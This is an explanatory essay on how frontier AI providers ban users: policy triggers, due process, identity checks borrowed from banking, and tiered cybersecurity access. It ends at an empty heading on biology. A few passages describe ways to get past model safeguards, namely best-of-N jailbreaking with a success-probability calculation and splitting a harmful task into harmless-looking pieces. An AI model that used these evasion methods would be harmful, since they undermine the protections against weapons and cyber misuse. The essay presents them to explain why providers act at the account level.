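# Banning users from frontier AI models: criteria, evidence and appeals

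## What a ban is, who imposes it and what due process means

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Providers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, offer access to them through apps, programming interfaces and cloud services. They also withdraw access from people they believe are misusing the models and from customers in places they do not serve, mostly to prevent harm such as cyberattacks, weapons development, fraud or harassment. A provider can err by banning a customer who did not break the rule (a wrongful ban) or by leaving access in place for one who did (a missed case). Stricter enforcement usually means more wrongful bans and fewer missed cases, and much of the argument over how providers should ban people is about that trade-off.

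A ban ends a customer's access indefinitely. Providers usually base bans on their usage policy, a published list of what their models may not be used for. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that developers make such a list enforceable by writing it into their terms of service or model licences, which allow them to limit a user's queries or close the account.

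### From refusal to ban

Several milder measures look like a ban to the user. In a refusal, the model itself declines a request, but the conversation can continue. In a blocked output, separate software stops an answer before the user has received all of it. A rate limit caps how many requests a customer can send in a given period. A suspension blocks access for a fixed time or until someone reviews the case.

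Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation, and OpenAI tells users much the same about its safety-check notices in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. Repeated high-risk requests, however, can lead to a loss of access. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, a classifier (software that sorts requests by risk) scores each request. If a customer's organisation repeatedly scores high, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious cybersecurity activity leads to a temporary suspension, and a customer who wants access back before the seven days are up can contact support.

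Acting on the account can be necessary even when the model can refuse, because a refusal stops only one request. A determined user can rephrase it, split the task into harmless-looking pieces or try again. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each variation had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds would be 1 − 0.99^N, or about 87% for 200 attempts. Real variations resemble one another, so the true figure would usually be lower, but a safeguard that works 99% of the time is still weak against someone with unlimited tries.

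Misuse is harder to catch when a user splits the task into pieces, because each piece can look harmless. OpenAI says of violence in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that one message may seem harmless while the pattern across conversations does not. A reviewer who judges requests one at a time will miss that pattern. Acting on it requires a target that lasts longer than a single request, and the account is the obvious candidate.

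A ban is imperfect because closing an account does not remove the person. OpenAI says it may ban the same user's other accounts and try to stop new ones, and Anthropic's policy forbids using another account to get round a ban. A ban also ends the customer's legitimate uses. *Deplatforming*, law professor Ganesh Sitaraman's 2023 history of how American inns, railways, telephone companies and banks have excluded people, separates conduct bans from entity bans. An innkeeper could turn away a drunk traveller only while he was drunk, but could turn away a known thief even when he was not stealing. An account ban is like the rule about thieves because it excludes the customer whatever they are doing, whereas refusing a single request is like the rule about drunkenness. An account ban therefore needs better evidence and some way of correcting mistakes.

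### What the provider can see

How much a provider knows about a customer depends on the channel of access.

In a consumer app, the provider deals directly with the user. It holds the account details and, in Anthropic's case, also keeps the prompts and answers.

Companies use the API to build a model into their own products, so the provider's customer is usually a business, and the provider may know nothing about that business's users. OpenAI asks developers to attach a "safety identifier" to each request, which is a stable label for each end user, scrambled so that it doesn't reveal their name or email address. This lets OpenAI block one person for misuse that could otherwise lead to the whole organisation losing access. But OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so an end user blocked by mistake has no direct way to regain access. OpenAI also relies on the developer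 to stop blocked users from opening new accounts with new identifiers.

Cloud resale puts another company between the model's maker and the customer, and the arrangements have changed within months. On Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells many companies' models, model providers historically saw none of the customers' data. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that this changed in June 2026, when customers who wanted Anthropic's newest models had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, that is no longer the case, and AWS now stores this material itself, does any human review and does not share it with the model's maker. AWS can also suspend customers itself, including those who don't answer its emailed questions. On Microsoft's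 Foundry service, customers sign in through Microsoft's identity system, but Microsoft says Anthropic runs the model and processes the data, so one company may know who the customer is while another sees their prompts.

Large businesses have pushed for the provider to hold even less data. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, announced in September 2026, customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's software still scans a rolling window of traffic, but it sends its flags (automated signals that something may be wrong) to the customer's staff. This should work well against a rogue employee or a stolen password, but it looks much weaker when the organisation itself is the problem, because the people checking the flags work for it.

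Trusted access, by contrast, gives a vetted user capabilities or looser safeguards that the public does not get, in exchange for more information from the user. OpenAI ties its basic approval for cybersecurity work to a particular person or service, project, model and product. Someone who loses trusted access but keeps the ordinary service has not been banned, although the practical loss may be large for a security researcher.

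### Whom a restriction targets, and who orders it

The narrowest target of a ban is the account. An organisation can also lose access while its members keep theirs. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a user in good standing may log in to find that their employer's organisation is on hold for unusual activity. Country restrictions come from the supported-region policy, the provider's rule on where, and for which owners, its service is available. A restriction based on nationality also applies to citizens living abroad, such as those working in California, whom a country restriction would not affect.

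The wider a rule's target, the less closely the rule matches the risk. A rule is over-inclusive if it reaches people who pose no risk and under-inclusive if it leaves out people who do. These are faults in the rule, whereas wrongful bans and missed cases are faults in applying it. A student who loses an account for signing up from an unsupported country has not been wrongfully banned, even if the student's work is harmless. An appeal that covers only whether the provider applied its rule correctly will not help. Clear rules inevitably fit some cases badly. Sitaraman's example is the airport limit on liquids, where 3.1 ounces of toothpaste is hardly more dangerous than 3.

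Companies impose most bans under their contracts with users. Governments and courts can also order bans, which the company then carries out. In June 2026, Anthropic responded to a US directive against use by foreign nationals by withdrawing two models from everyone. In April 2026, a woman suing OpenAI asked a California judge to keep her former boyfriend off ChatGPT, alleging that he had used it to stalk and threaten her. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) reports that the judge ordered his accounts to stay suspended until a hearing on May 6. The man was not a party to the case, and nobody heard his side.

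Who decides on a ban matters because constitutional rights in the United States mostly bind the state. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who wrote the post, saw no free-speech problem if OpenAI chose on its own to drop the user. He saw a serious problem if a court ordered the company to do so without hearing from the man, though he allowed that such an emergency order might sometimes be justified.

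### The elements of due process

Due process is the fair procedure that a decision-maker owes a person when taking something away. Lawyers draw up the list in different ways, but it usually includes:

- a rule that the person could have known in advance;
- notice that a decision is coming or has been made;
- the reasons, with enough of the facts to make a reply possible;
- a chance to answer;
- a decision-maker with no stake in the outcome;
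- review by someone who can reverse the decision.

How much due process a person gets, and when, depends on what is at stake. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court weighed the private interest affected, the risk of error and how far extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including cost. Sitaraman's history shows how much the process can vary. American electricity customers generally have a right to a hearing before their power is cut off. The government can put a suspected terrorist on the no-fly list without warning, and a traveller who contests the listing may never learn all the reasons and gets no live hearing. Cases without warning mostly involve very bad conduct or national security.

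AI providers offer some of the protections on the list, including published rules and appeals. Their commitment to giving notice and reasons is weaker. OpenAI says in *Transparency & content moderation* that it "may" notify users with details and reasons. Impartiality is the weakest protection. Anthropic's Safeguards team runs the detection systems, enforces the policy and handles the appeals. Different people within the team may do these jobs, but no outsider is involved.

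The standard of proof is how sure a decision-maker must be. US law has five levels. Strictly speaking, the lowest two are thresholds for investigating or arresting someone, and courts use only the top three to decide cases.

| Standard | What it requires | Typical use in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts, more than a hunch, pointing to possible wrongdoing | A brief police stop |
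| Probable cause | Facts that make wrongdoing fairly probable | An arrest or search warrant |
| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not, so just over 50% | Most civil lawsuits |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | Committing someone to a psychiatric hospital |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt left about guilt | A criminal conviction |

Only the preponderance standard has an agreed number; courts mostly decline to put percentages on the others. Providers' wording implies several different standards. Anthropic's usage policy allows it to terminate access "if we suspect that you may have violated" the rules. Read literally, that lets the company close an account on grounds that would permit American police to stop someone briefly but not to arrest them. Its transparency page, *System Trust and Reporting*, uses firmer wording, "if we learn that a user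 has violated our policies". OpenAI blocks an end user's identifier for a "high confidence" violation. Reviewers may well require stronger evidence in practice than the contract does, but customers can't tell whether they do.

### Whether a private company owes any of this

The case against requiring due process starts with freedom of contract. The customer accepted terms that let the provider end the service, and a business may normally choose its customers. A provider that finds an attack in progress also cannot hold a hearing first, and a full account of the evidence would show the attacker which signals to avoid next time. Anthropic alone banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, too many to give each one a trial. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek, whose work Sitaraman discusses, argues that for online platforms of this size, well-designed general rules work better than court-like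 rulings on each case, even if the rules fit somewhat badly.

Sitaraman's history weakens the contract argument. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, courts let railways and telegraph companies exclude people for breaking their terms of service, but the companies still had a duty to serve everyone else. Carriers could not refuse passengers out of malice or for their politics, and they generally could not shut out competitors. A similar limit on AI providers could conflict with Anthropic's policy, which forbids training a model on Claude's outputs without permission. But these duties applied to particular trades, mostly ones that people could not easily do without. The argument applies to AI only if access to a frontier model is becoming that kind of service.

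The evidence on how much customers depend on frontier models is mixed. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that after the June withdrawal, more than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the US government that it was "essential" for defenders to have such tools. But they had lost two models, and Anthropic's others still worked. Few companies offer frontier models, so a customer banned by one still has some equal substitutes, though few. That would change if providers began to share their lists of banned users. American banks already do something similar through ChexSystems, an agency that reports on customers' past account problems, and critics cited by Sitaraman say it is "nearly impossible" to challenge an exclusion there.

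The arguments from speed and secrecy are sound, but they justify less than providers sometimes assume. Urgency can justify suspending an account before hearing from the customer, but the hearing should still follow. Secrecy can justify withholding how the provider detected something, but hardly ever which rule the customer broke. Scale is the harder objection. The best answer is probably to offer little procedure for a seven-day limit or a throwaway account, and much more for a permanent ban on a person or business that has built its work on the service. Leniency can also harm people. The plaintiff in the California case alleges that OpenAI had once banned the man over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, upheld the ban on appeal, and then restored his account the next day with an apology.

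## Writing the grounds for a ban

Providers set out their grounds for a ban in two documents. The usage policy covers misuse of the model, and the terms of service cover the account, including who may hold one, how they pay and what they may build with the model.

### What the rules forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, and Anthropic's policy, in force since November 12, forbid many of the same uses, including weapons development, breaking into other people's systems, promoting violence or self-harm, sexual exploitation of children, fraud, harassment and election interference. Both companies also require human review when AI helps make high-stakes decisions, such as those about loans or jobs. They differ on politics, gambling and sexual content. OpenAI forbids political campaigning, lobbying and real-money gambling. Anthropic forbids all sexually explicit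 content, while OpenAI's list covers sexual violence, intimate content made without consent and anything sexual involving minors.

Google's December 2024 Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy covers similar ground more briefly, but Google reserves the right to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. The January 2025 policy of xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, was vaguer still. It let users do as they liked as long as they were a "good human", obeyed the law, did no harm and respected the model's guardrails.

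Other grounds have little or nothing to do with what a customer asks the model. The main ones come from the two usage policies and from OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025).

| Ground | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Age | At least 13, with a parent's permission below 18 | At least 18 |
| Sharing | No sharing of an account or its login | The same |
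| Multiple accounts | No getting round rate limits or restrictions | No extra accounts to avoid detection or a ban |
| Payment | A failed payment can lead to a downgrade or suspension | No stolen or unauthorised payment methods |
| Location | No use in countries under US embargo | No use outside supported regions |
| Resale | Services that pass on direct access need approval | No unauthorised resale or proxying |

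OpenAI may also close a free account that nobody has used for a year, after giving notice. Some of these rules help with safety, since scammers, for example, often open accounts in bulk with stolen cards. But a 17-year-old using Claude for homework has broken a rule without misusing the model, and a ban notice that gives only "a violation of our terms" as the reason would not distinguish the student from the scammer.

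### The words that set the trigger

A ground also needs a trigger, the wording that sets what the provider must believe before it acts. OpenAI's terms let it close an account "if we determine" that the customer broke the rules, that the law requires closure, or that the customer's use "could cause risk or harm" to anyone. Its usage policy lets it withhold access where "we reasonably believe it necessary" to protect its service, its users or anyone else. The May 2024 version of Google's general terms lets it act against customers who "materially or repeatedly" break the rules, and also on legal and harm-related grounds.

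These differences could matter in a dispute. An arbitrator can test whether a belief was reasonable by looking at what the company knew at the time. "Determine" requires the company to reach a conclusion but doesn't specify how good the evidence must be. Google's phrase instead concerns how serious the breach must be.

The broadest clauses make the specific ones almost unnecessary. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it or anyone else to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, that would cover a journalist who published an embarrassing conversation with Claude, whether or not Anthropic would ever apply it that way. The same terms let Anthropic suspend or discontinue a customer's access "at any time without notice to you", unless the two have agreed otherwise. Anthropic may also suspend a business customer if supplying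 them would cause "a material increase in the cost" of the service, according to an excerpt from its Commercial Terms published by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

### Anthropic's change of October 2026

Anthropic announced a new version of its usage policy on October 8 in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), and the policy took effect on November 12. The company described most of the changes as clarifications. For example, it had found state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Its rules already forbade this, but they were scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. A new section combines them and covers both political and commercial deception. It also forbids planting misleading material in the sources that search engines and AI systems use to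 answer questions.

Anthropic loosened some rules. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that political campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on using Claude for personalised vote targeting, and that Anthropic no longer lists journalism as a high-risk use.

Anthropic also lowered the threshold for acting against a user. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) recorded the wording in April as "If we learn that you have violated our Usage Policy", while the current wording requires only suspicion. A plausible innocent explanation is that Anthropic added warnings to its list of penalties at the same time, as ConductAtlas also recorded, and a company can reasonably warn someone on a suspicion. But the same trigger governs termination, and Anthropic could have kept the old wording for bans and used the new one for warnings. By comparison,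 OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) already contained the phrase "reasonably believe".

The change that drew the most press attention was a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The ban is in a section that otherwise protects people, next to rules on bullying and self-harm. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes Anthropic as saying the rule is for "extreme cases" in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". The company said the rule does not cover ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes or model testing.

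Those assurances appear in the announcement, while only the words "sustained" and "needless" narrow the rule in the policy itself. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reported that Claude mainly enforces the rule by ending the conversation, and that the policy does not explicitly mention banning anyone for breaking it. But Anthropic's general enforcement clause applies to every rule in the policy, so a ban remains possible. Moving the exclusions into the policy would protect customers better.

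### Testing a ground on three cases

Three questions help in judging a ground for a ban. Could a user tell in advance that the act is forbidden? Does the rule depend on the user's conduct, intent or identity? Does it serve safety or the provider's business? The second question matters because a provider can often see conduct in its logs but has to infer intent and needs outside information to establish identity.

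**A penetration tester asks for exploit code.** Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weak points. Anthropic's policy serves these testers fairly well. It forbids exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's permission, but expressly exempts lawful testing on the user's own systems, with the owner's authorisation, or within a bug bounty programme, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws. A tester with a signed contract can therefore tell in advance that the work is allowed. But Anthropic sees only the request for exploit code, not the contract, and a thief's request could look identical. The rule is clear and plainly about safety, but whether a user has broken it depends on a fact outside the conversation, so wrongful bans are likely unless the provider asks for proof.

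OpenAI's usage policy is less helpful here. It forbids the "compromise, or breach of another's system", including "malicious or abusive cyber activity", with no express exemption for authorised testing. A tester has to assume that permission makes the work non-malicious. The policy also forbids "unsolicited safety testing" without specifying whose systems this covers. It may well mean tests of OpenAI's own models, but a tester could not be sure.

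**A novelist writes about a massacre.** Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic forbids describing one. OpenAI's ban on using its services for "terrorism or violence" most naturally covers real violence, so the novelist should be safe unless the research includes working instructions for a bomb. Anthropic's rule is harder to apply because it forbids users to "promote, trivialize, or glorify graphic violence". A sombre account of the killings clearly complies, but a reviewer who reads only two pages of a black comedy, or of a book narrated by an unrepentant killer, might think it trivialises or glorifies violence. Anthropic exempts disclosed fiction from its rule on impersonation but not from its rules generally. Google's artistic exception would help this novelist, although Google decides when to grant it.

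A ground for a ban can give users fair warning and still be far too broad. If the same novelist writes a love scene, Anthropic's policy is much clearer, because it forbids depicting "sexual intercourse or sex acts". That wording is easy to understand, but it covers a great many harmless novels.

Suppose a start-up asks a frontier model to label 50,000 customer emails, then trains a small model on those labels to sort new emails. Anthropic's usage policy forbids using outputs "to train an AI model" without prior authorisation, which covers the email sorter. However, the passage of the Commercial Terms reproduced by ConductAtlas refers to training "competing AI models". A founder who read only the contract could reasonably conclude that an email sorter was allowed.

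OpenAI's rule depends on the new model's purpose, because it bars customers from using OpenAI's models or outputs to help train models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own models or services. On a literal reading, the start-up's email sorter is a substitute even though it doesn't compete with ChatGPT, because it replaces API calls that the start-up would otherwise have paid OpenAI for. The policy allows exceptions in a customer's own agreement. In 2025, OpenAI's business terms included one for models that classify data and that the customer keeps in-house, which would probably have covered the sorter.

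People dispute whether this rule serves safety or commerce. OpenAI's older terms forbid using output to develop "models that compete with OpenAI". The November 2026 policy adds a safety reason, that training on outputs can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the change as a clarification of existing restrictions. The safety reason is serious, especially for large-scale distillation, where a developer trains one model on a stronger one's outputs. But it doesn't fit the rule very well. If missing safeguards were the whole concern, the rule would depend on how dangerous the new model was and would allow a harmless substitute. OpenAI instead forbids models that could substitute for its own, which are the ones that put its revenue at risk. The two concerns do overlap, because missing safeguards would matter in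 any model good enough to replace a frontier model.

### Broad clauses and commercial rivals

The best argument for broad clauses is that nobody can list every abuse in advance. Anthropic (2025) added a section on attacks against computers and networks, effective September 2025, after AI agents had made such attacks easier to carry out at scale. A provider that could act only on listed offences could not ban a new kind of attacker until it had rewritten its rules. OpenAI also promises at least 30 days' notice of changes to its terms that seriously disadvantage customers, so a new rule may take at least another month to apply.

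This supports a reserve power, but a narrower one than providers have given themselves. General rules against fraud, hacking and violence already cover most new techniques, as Anthropic found with the fake news sites. Where those rules don't apply, a provider could suspend an account on a reasonable belief that serious harm is likely, then publish a specific rule. It doesn't need a power to act on "detriment of any type".

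Defenders of vagueness also argue that precise rules show offenders how to stay just inside the line, which is true of numerical thresholds and detection signals but much less true of the rules themselves. OpenAI's training rule is among the most detailed in its policy, and the detail closes loopholes by covering people who supply only scores, rankings or filtered data, even if somebody else trains the model.

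The objection to broad clauses is that a company can use them against anyone it likes, including its rivals. The two best-known examples, both from 2025, involve Anthropic. In June, after press reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding start-up Windsurf, Windsurf said that Anthropic had cut most of its direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and added that computing capacity was short. The OpenAI deal then collapsed, the AI company Cognition bought Windsurf in July, and Cognition announced that full access to Claude was back. Under the test, the restriction was based on identity and served a commercial purpose, since access returned after Windsurf's expected owner changed and there had been no public allegation that Windsurf misused the model.

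In the second case, WIRED reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to its API for allegedly breaching its terms, which forbid customers to build a competing product. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

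Critics of broad clauses fear that providers will cut off competitors and cite safety as the reason. In these cases, Anthropic did cut off a rival and a company it expected a rival to own, but both times it openly gave commercial reasons. The clause against competing products is still worrying because it is so broad. Anthropic's consumer terms cover "any products or services that compete with our Services", and the company now sells help with coding, research and office work. As it adds services, more of its customers become competitors without changing anything they do.

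Providers could reduce the problem by listing commercial grounds separately from safety grounds and setting different procedures for each. They have little need to cut off a competitor quickly, since it would mostly use advance notice to move its customers to another model. In Windsurf's case, sixty days' notice would have used some of Anthropic's scarce computing capacity, but developers who had done nothing wrong would not have lost a tool within the week.

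## Establishing who the customer is: what AI providers borrow from banks

A provider cannot enforce an age limit, a rule against second accounts or a rule against rivals unless it knows who is behind an account, and prompts rarely reveal that. Banks have had the same problem since governments made them help look for criminal money. They run identity, ownership and risk checks, known as know-your-customer (KYC) checks. AI providers have copied parts of these checks, and the banks' longer record gives some idea of what they achieve and whom they hurt.

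### How a bank checks a customer

In the United States, the duties come mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and the Treasury rules made under it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, sets standards that more than 200 countries and territories have agreed to follow.

When a small import company applies for an account at an American bank, the bank first identifies the company by collecting its name, address and tax number. An individual would also give a date of birth. The bank then verifies those details using documents such as incorporation papers or independent records such as a credit agency's. It needs a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is, but it doesn't have to be certain.

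Next, the bank identifies the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. Under the Treasury's 2016 rule on customer due diligence, these are everyone who holds at least 25% of the company, directly or indirectly, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. Owners can easily fall below this threshold. If five siblings each own a fifth of the import company and one of them manages it, the bank has to record only that one. The bank must also verify that the named owners are real people, but it can usually take the company's word that they are the owners.

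The bank then assigns the company to a risk tier. Under what the FATF calls a risk-based approach, customers who look riskier get more questions and more frequent reviews. An importer that handles a lot of cash from a country with weak controls would probably have to explain where its money comes from, while a local bakery might not.

Once the account is open, software compares transactions with what the bank expects of that customer and raises alerts for staff to examine. If the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that transactions of $5,000 or more involve criminal money, it must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury, normally within 30 days. This standard of proof is low, close to what American police need for a brief stop. It is reasonable for a report, which only prompts investigators to look, but it is a weak basis for closing an account. US law does not require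 a bank to close an account because it has filed a report.

### Reports the customer may not know about

US law forbids a bank to tell anyone involved in a transaction that it has reported the transaction. Wilfully disclosing a report is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The FATF's standards contain a similar ban on "tipping off". They also allow a bank that suspects money laundering to stop asking identity questions and file a report instead, if it believes the questions would alert the customer.

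This secrecy is meant to stop a launderer from moving the money or destroying records before investigators arrive, but it also limits the reasons a bank can give. A bank that closed the importer's account and explained that it had reported three transfers in March would be breaking the law. It could lawfully discuss some of the underlying facts, because the secrecy covers only the report and anything that would reveal its existence. But a bank can't easily be sure which explanations would let the customer guess that a report exists, so the safest course is to give none. An innocent importer then doesn't know what to respond to, even if one invoice would have cleared up the suspicion.

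This law does not apply to an AI provider that closes an account for breaking its usage policy. The provider may have good reasons to hide how it detected something, but unlike a bank, it can't cite this law to justify its silence.

### False alarms and unwanted customers

Most monitoring alerts at banks do not result in a suspicious activity report. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions for a 2018 study. In the previous year they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. If each report came from a single alert, 96% of the alerts produced no report. The true share is probably somewhat lower, since one report can draw on several alerts.

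At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up enquiry from law enforcement. Combined with the share of alerts that became reports, that gives roughly one enquiry for every 600 alerts. The institute wanted lighter rules, so it had an interest in showing waste, and investigators can also search the reports without contacting the bank. Still, the figures leave little doubt that an alert on its own is almost no evidence of guilt. The checks also miss most of the money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal proceeds moving through the financial system.

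Checking a risky customer costs a bank money, and the account may bring in very little. The bank can also be fined heavily if it misses a launderer, whereas a customer it wrongly refuses usually just goes away. Banks have responded by de-risking, which means dropping or refusing whole classes of customers instead of assessing each one. The US Treasury's 2023 de-risking strategy listed small money-transfer firms and charities working in dangerous countries among those worst affected, and identified profitability as the main cause. In a 2018 report, the US Government Accountability Office estimated from a survey that 80% of banks near the Mexican border had limited or refused accounts for customers in high-risk groups because those customers attracted extra oversight.

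De-risking can also defeat its own purpose. A charity that loses its bank may move its money in cash or through an informal dealer, where nobody monitors it.

Account closures became a political issue in the United States after conservatives, gun sellers and cryptocurrency firms complained that banks had dropped them for their views or their line of business. On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans". In it, he called for banks to base such decisions on individual, objective and risk-based analysis. He also told regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance for supervising banks, and to look for banks that had closed accounts over customers' politics, religion or lawful business.

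In October 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed a rule to stop their examiners from pressing banks to close accounts on reputational grounds. In December, the OCC published preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had all restricted business with some lawful industries, or required extra approval for it, between 2020 and 2023. These industries included oil and gas, firearms, tobacco and cryptocurrency. The findings cover the banks' policies towards industries, so they provide little information about how many individual customers lost accounts or why.

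The order's test of individual, risk-based analysis is good, whatever the order's politics. AI providers would not always pass it. Anthropic's consumer terms, for instance, still allow the company to act against a customer because of reputational harm.

### Identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI providers began with the first two steps, identifying the customer and verifying the details. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that OpenAI launched organisation verification in April 2025 as a condition for using its advanced models through the API. Verification required a government ID, and each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days.

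The checks have since grown. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to supply its legal name, address, registration or tax number, and proof that the applicant has authority to act for it. OpenAI may compare these with official registers and run compliance or risk screening. When it asks for personal identification, it requires an original photo ID and sometimes a selfie, and a person can verify only one account or organisation. OpenAI also occasionally asks ordinary users for ID to confirm eligibility and makes no exceptions, according to *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*.

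Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona Identities, to verify users' identities. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user shows a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card to a camera and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic can ask for this when the user tries to access certain capabilities, or as part of what it calls routine integrity checks. Persona keeps the images. Anthropic can view them on Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but does not store its own copies.

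The banks' third step, identifying a business's beneficial owners, is mostly missing from the AI providers' checks. Neither company asks for the owners' names in its published instructions for verifying a business, although OpenAI may request further information. A company can therefore prove that it exists without revealing who owns it, which makes any rule that depends on ownership harder to enforce.

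Anthropic and OpenAI treat failed verification differently. Anthropic allows several attempts and then invites the user to contact its staff. OpenAI's verification results "cannot be manually overridden", and the company gives no further details about individual decisions. Its applicants can appeal only if the particular verification process offers an appeal. An applicant who fails risk screening therefore has no idea what to correct, though one rejected for a blurry photograph can usually work out what to do next.

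Failing most of these checks has mild consequences. A customer who fails OpenAI's organisation verification, for example, keeps the access they already had. The consequences are more serious when a check decides whether someone can keep an ordinary account, and some users have lost theirs after showing a Russian passport.

### Trusted access for cybersecurity

Trusted access programmes are the closest thing AI providers have to a bank's risk tiers. The blog post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's cybersecurity programme with the extra scrutiny that banks give higher-risk customers. The comparison is fair. The main difference is that a bank must check every customer, whereas most users of an AI model never deal with these programmes, which are for people who want looser safeguards.

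OpenAI opened its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for users who supplied more evidence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) dates the current tiers, Blue and Red, to August 10. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* replaced a single level of access with three tiers in October.

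| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals, companies and governments | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | For individuals: age 18 or over, ID check, paid plan, physical security key |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Companies | Advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Review of the organisation and its intended work |
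| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity or business check, description of the work |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Professional evidence, staff background checks, controlled devices |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Authority to test such systems, review with the US government |

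These programmes can establish whether a penetration tester who asks for exploit code is authorised to do the work, which the request alone does not show. Anthropic requires in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. A testing firm can instead show one recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation or public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without any of these must have been registered for at least a year, describe its services publicly, employ two certified testers and produce a redacted contract, test report or client reference.

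That is far more informative than a passport, but it also excludes some honest people. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, which does not cover penetration testing, and a one-person firm without a recognised credential cannot meet the requirement for two testers. The banks' history suggests watching how this group is treated, because assessing a lone tester properly might cost as much as assessing a large firm and would bring in much less revenue.

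Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. An applicant who qualifies only for a lower tier receives it, and a rejected applicant may try again after seven days. This is better treatment than a bank normally gives someone it refuses, and the published list of evidence shows what a stronger application would contain. OpenAI's criteria are looser, covering identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. They leave OpenAI room to judge unusual cases but make a refusal hard to predict.

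Both companies also protect approved accounts from theft. Individual members of Daybreak must use a physical security key whose login credential cannot be copied to another device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave a deadline of September 1, 2026, but OpenAI's current instructions give existing members until October 1. From December 15, Anthropic's lowest tier will require login methods that resist phishing. These rules address a weakness in any identity check, which shows who opened the account but not who is using it a month later.

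OpenAI acknowledges that it removed individual Daybreak Blue members while correcting a fault in its verification process, and calls this "our error". It told them to reapply under its current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, one member describes reapplying after more than a month of approved access. The new check found the member ineligible, and support staff replied that they could not change the result or restore the old one.

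That is one customer's account, and the member may have failed a current requirement. But if the member had been eligible all along, nobody they could reach had the power to correct the mistake. OpenAI could have kept the old approvals in place during rechecking, except where it had a specific reason to doubt someone, or at least had a person review each failure.

### Trusted access for biology

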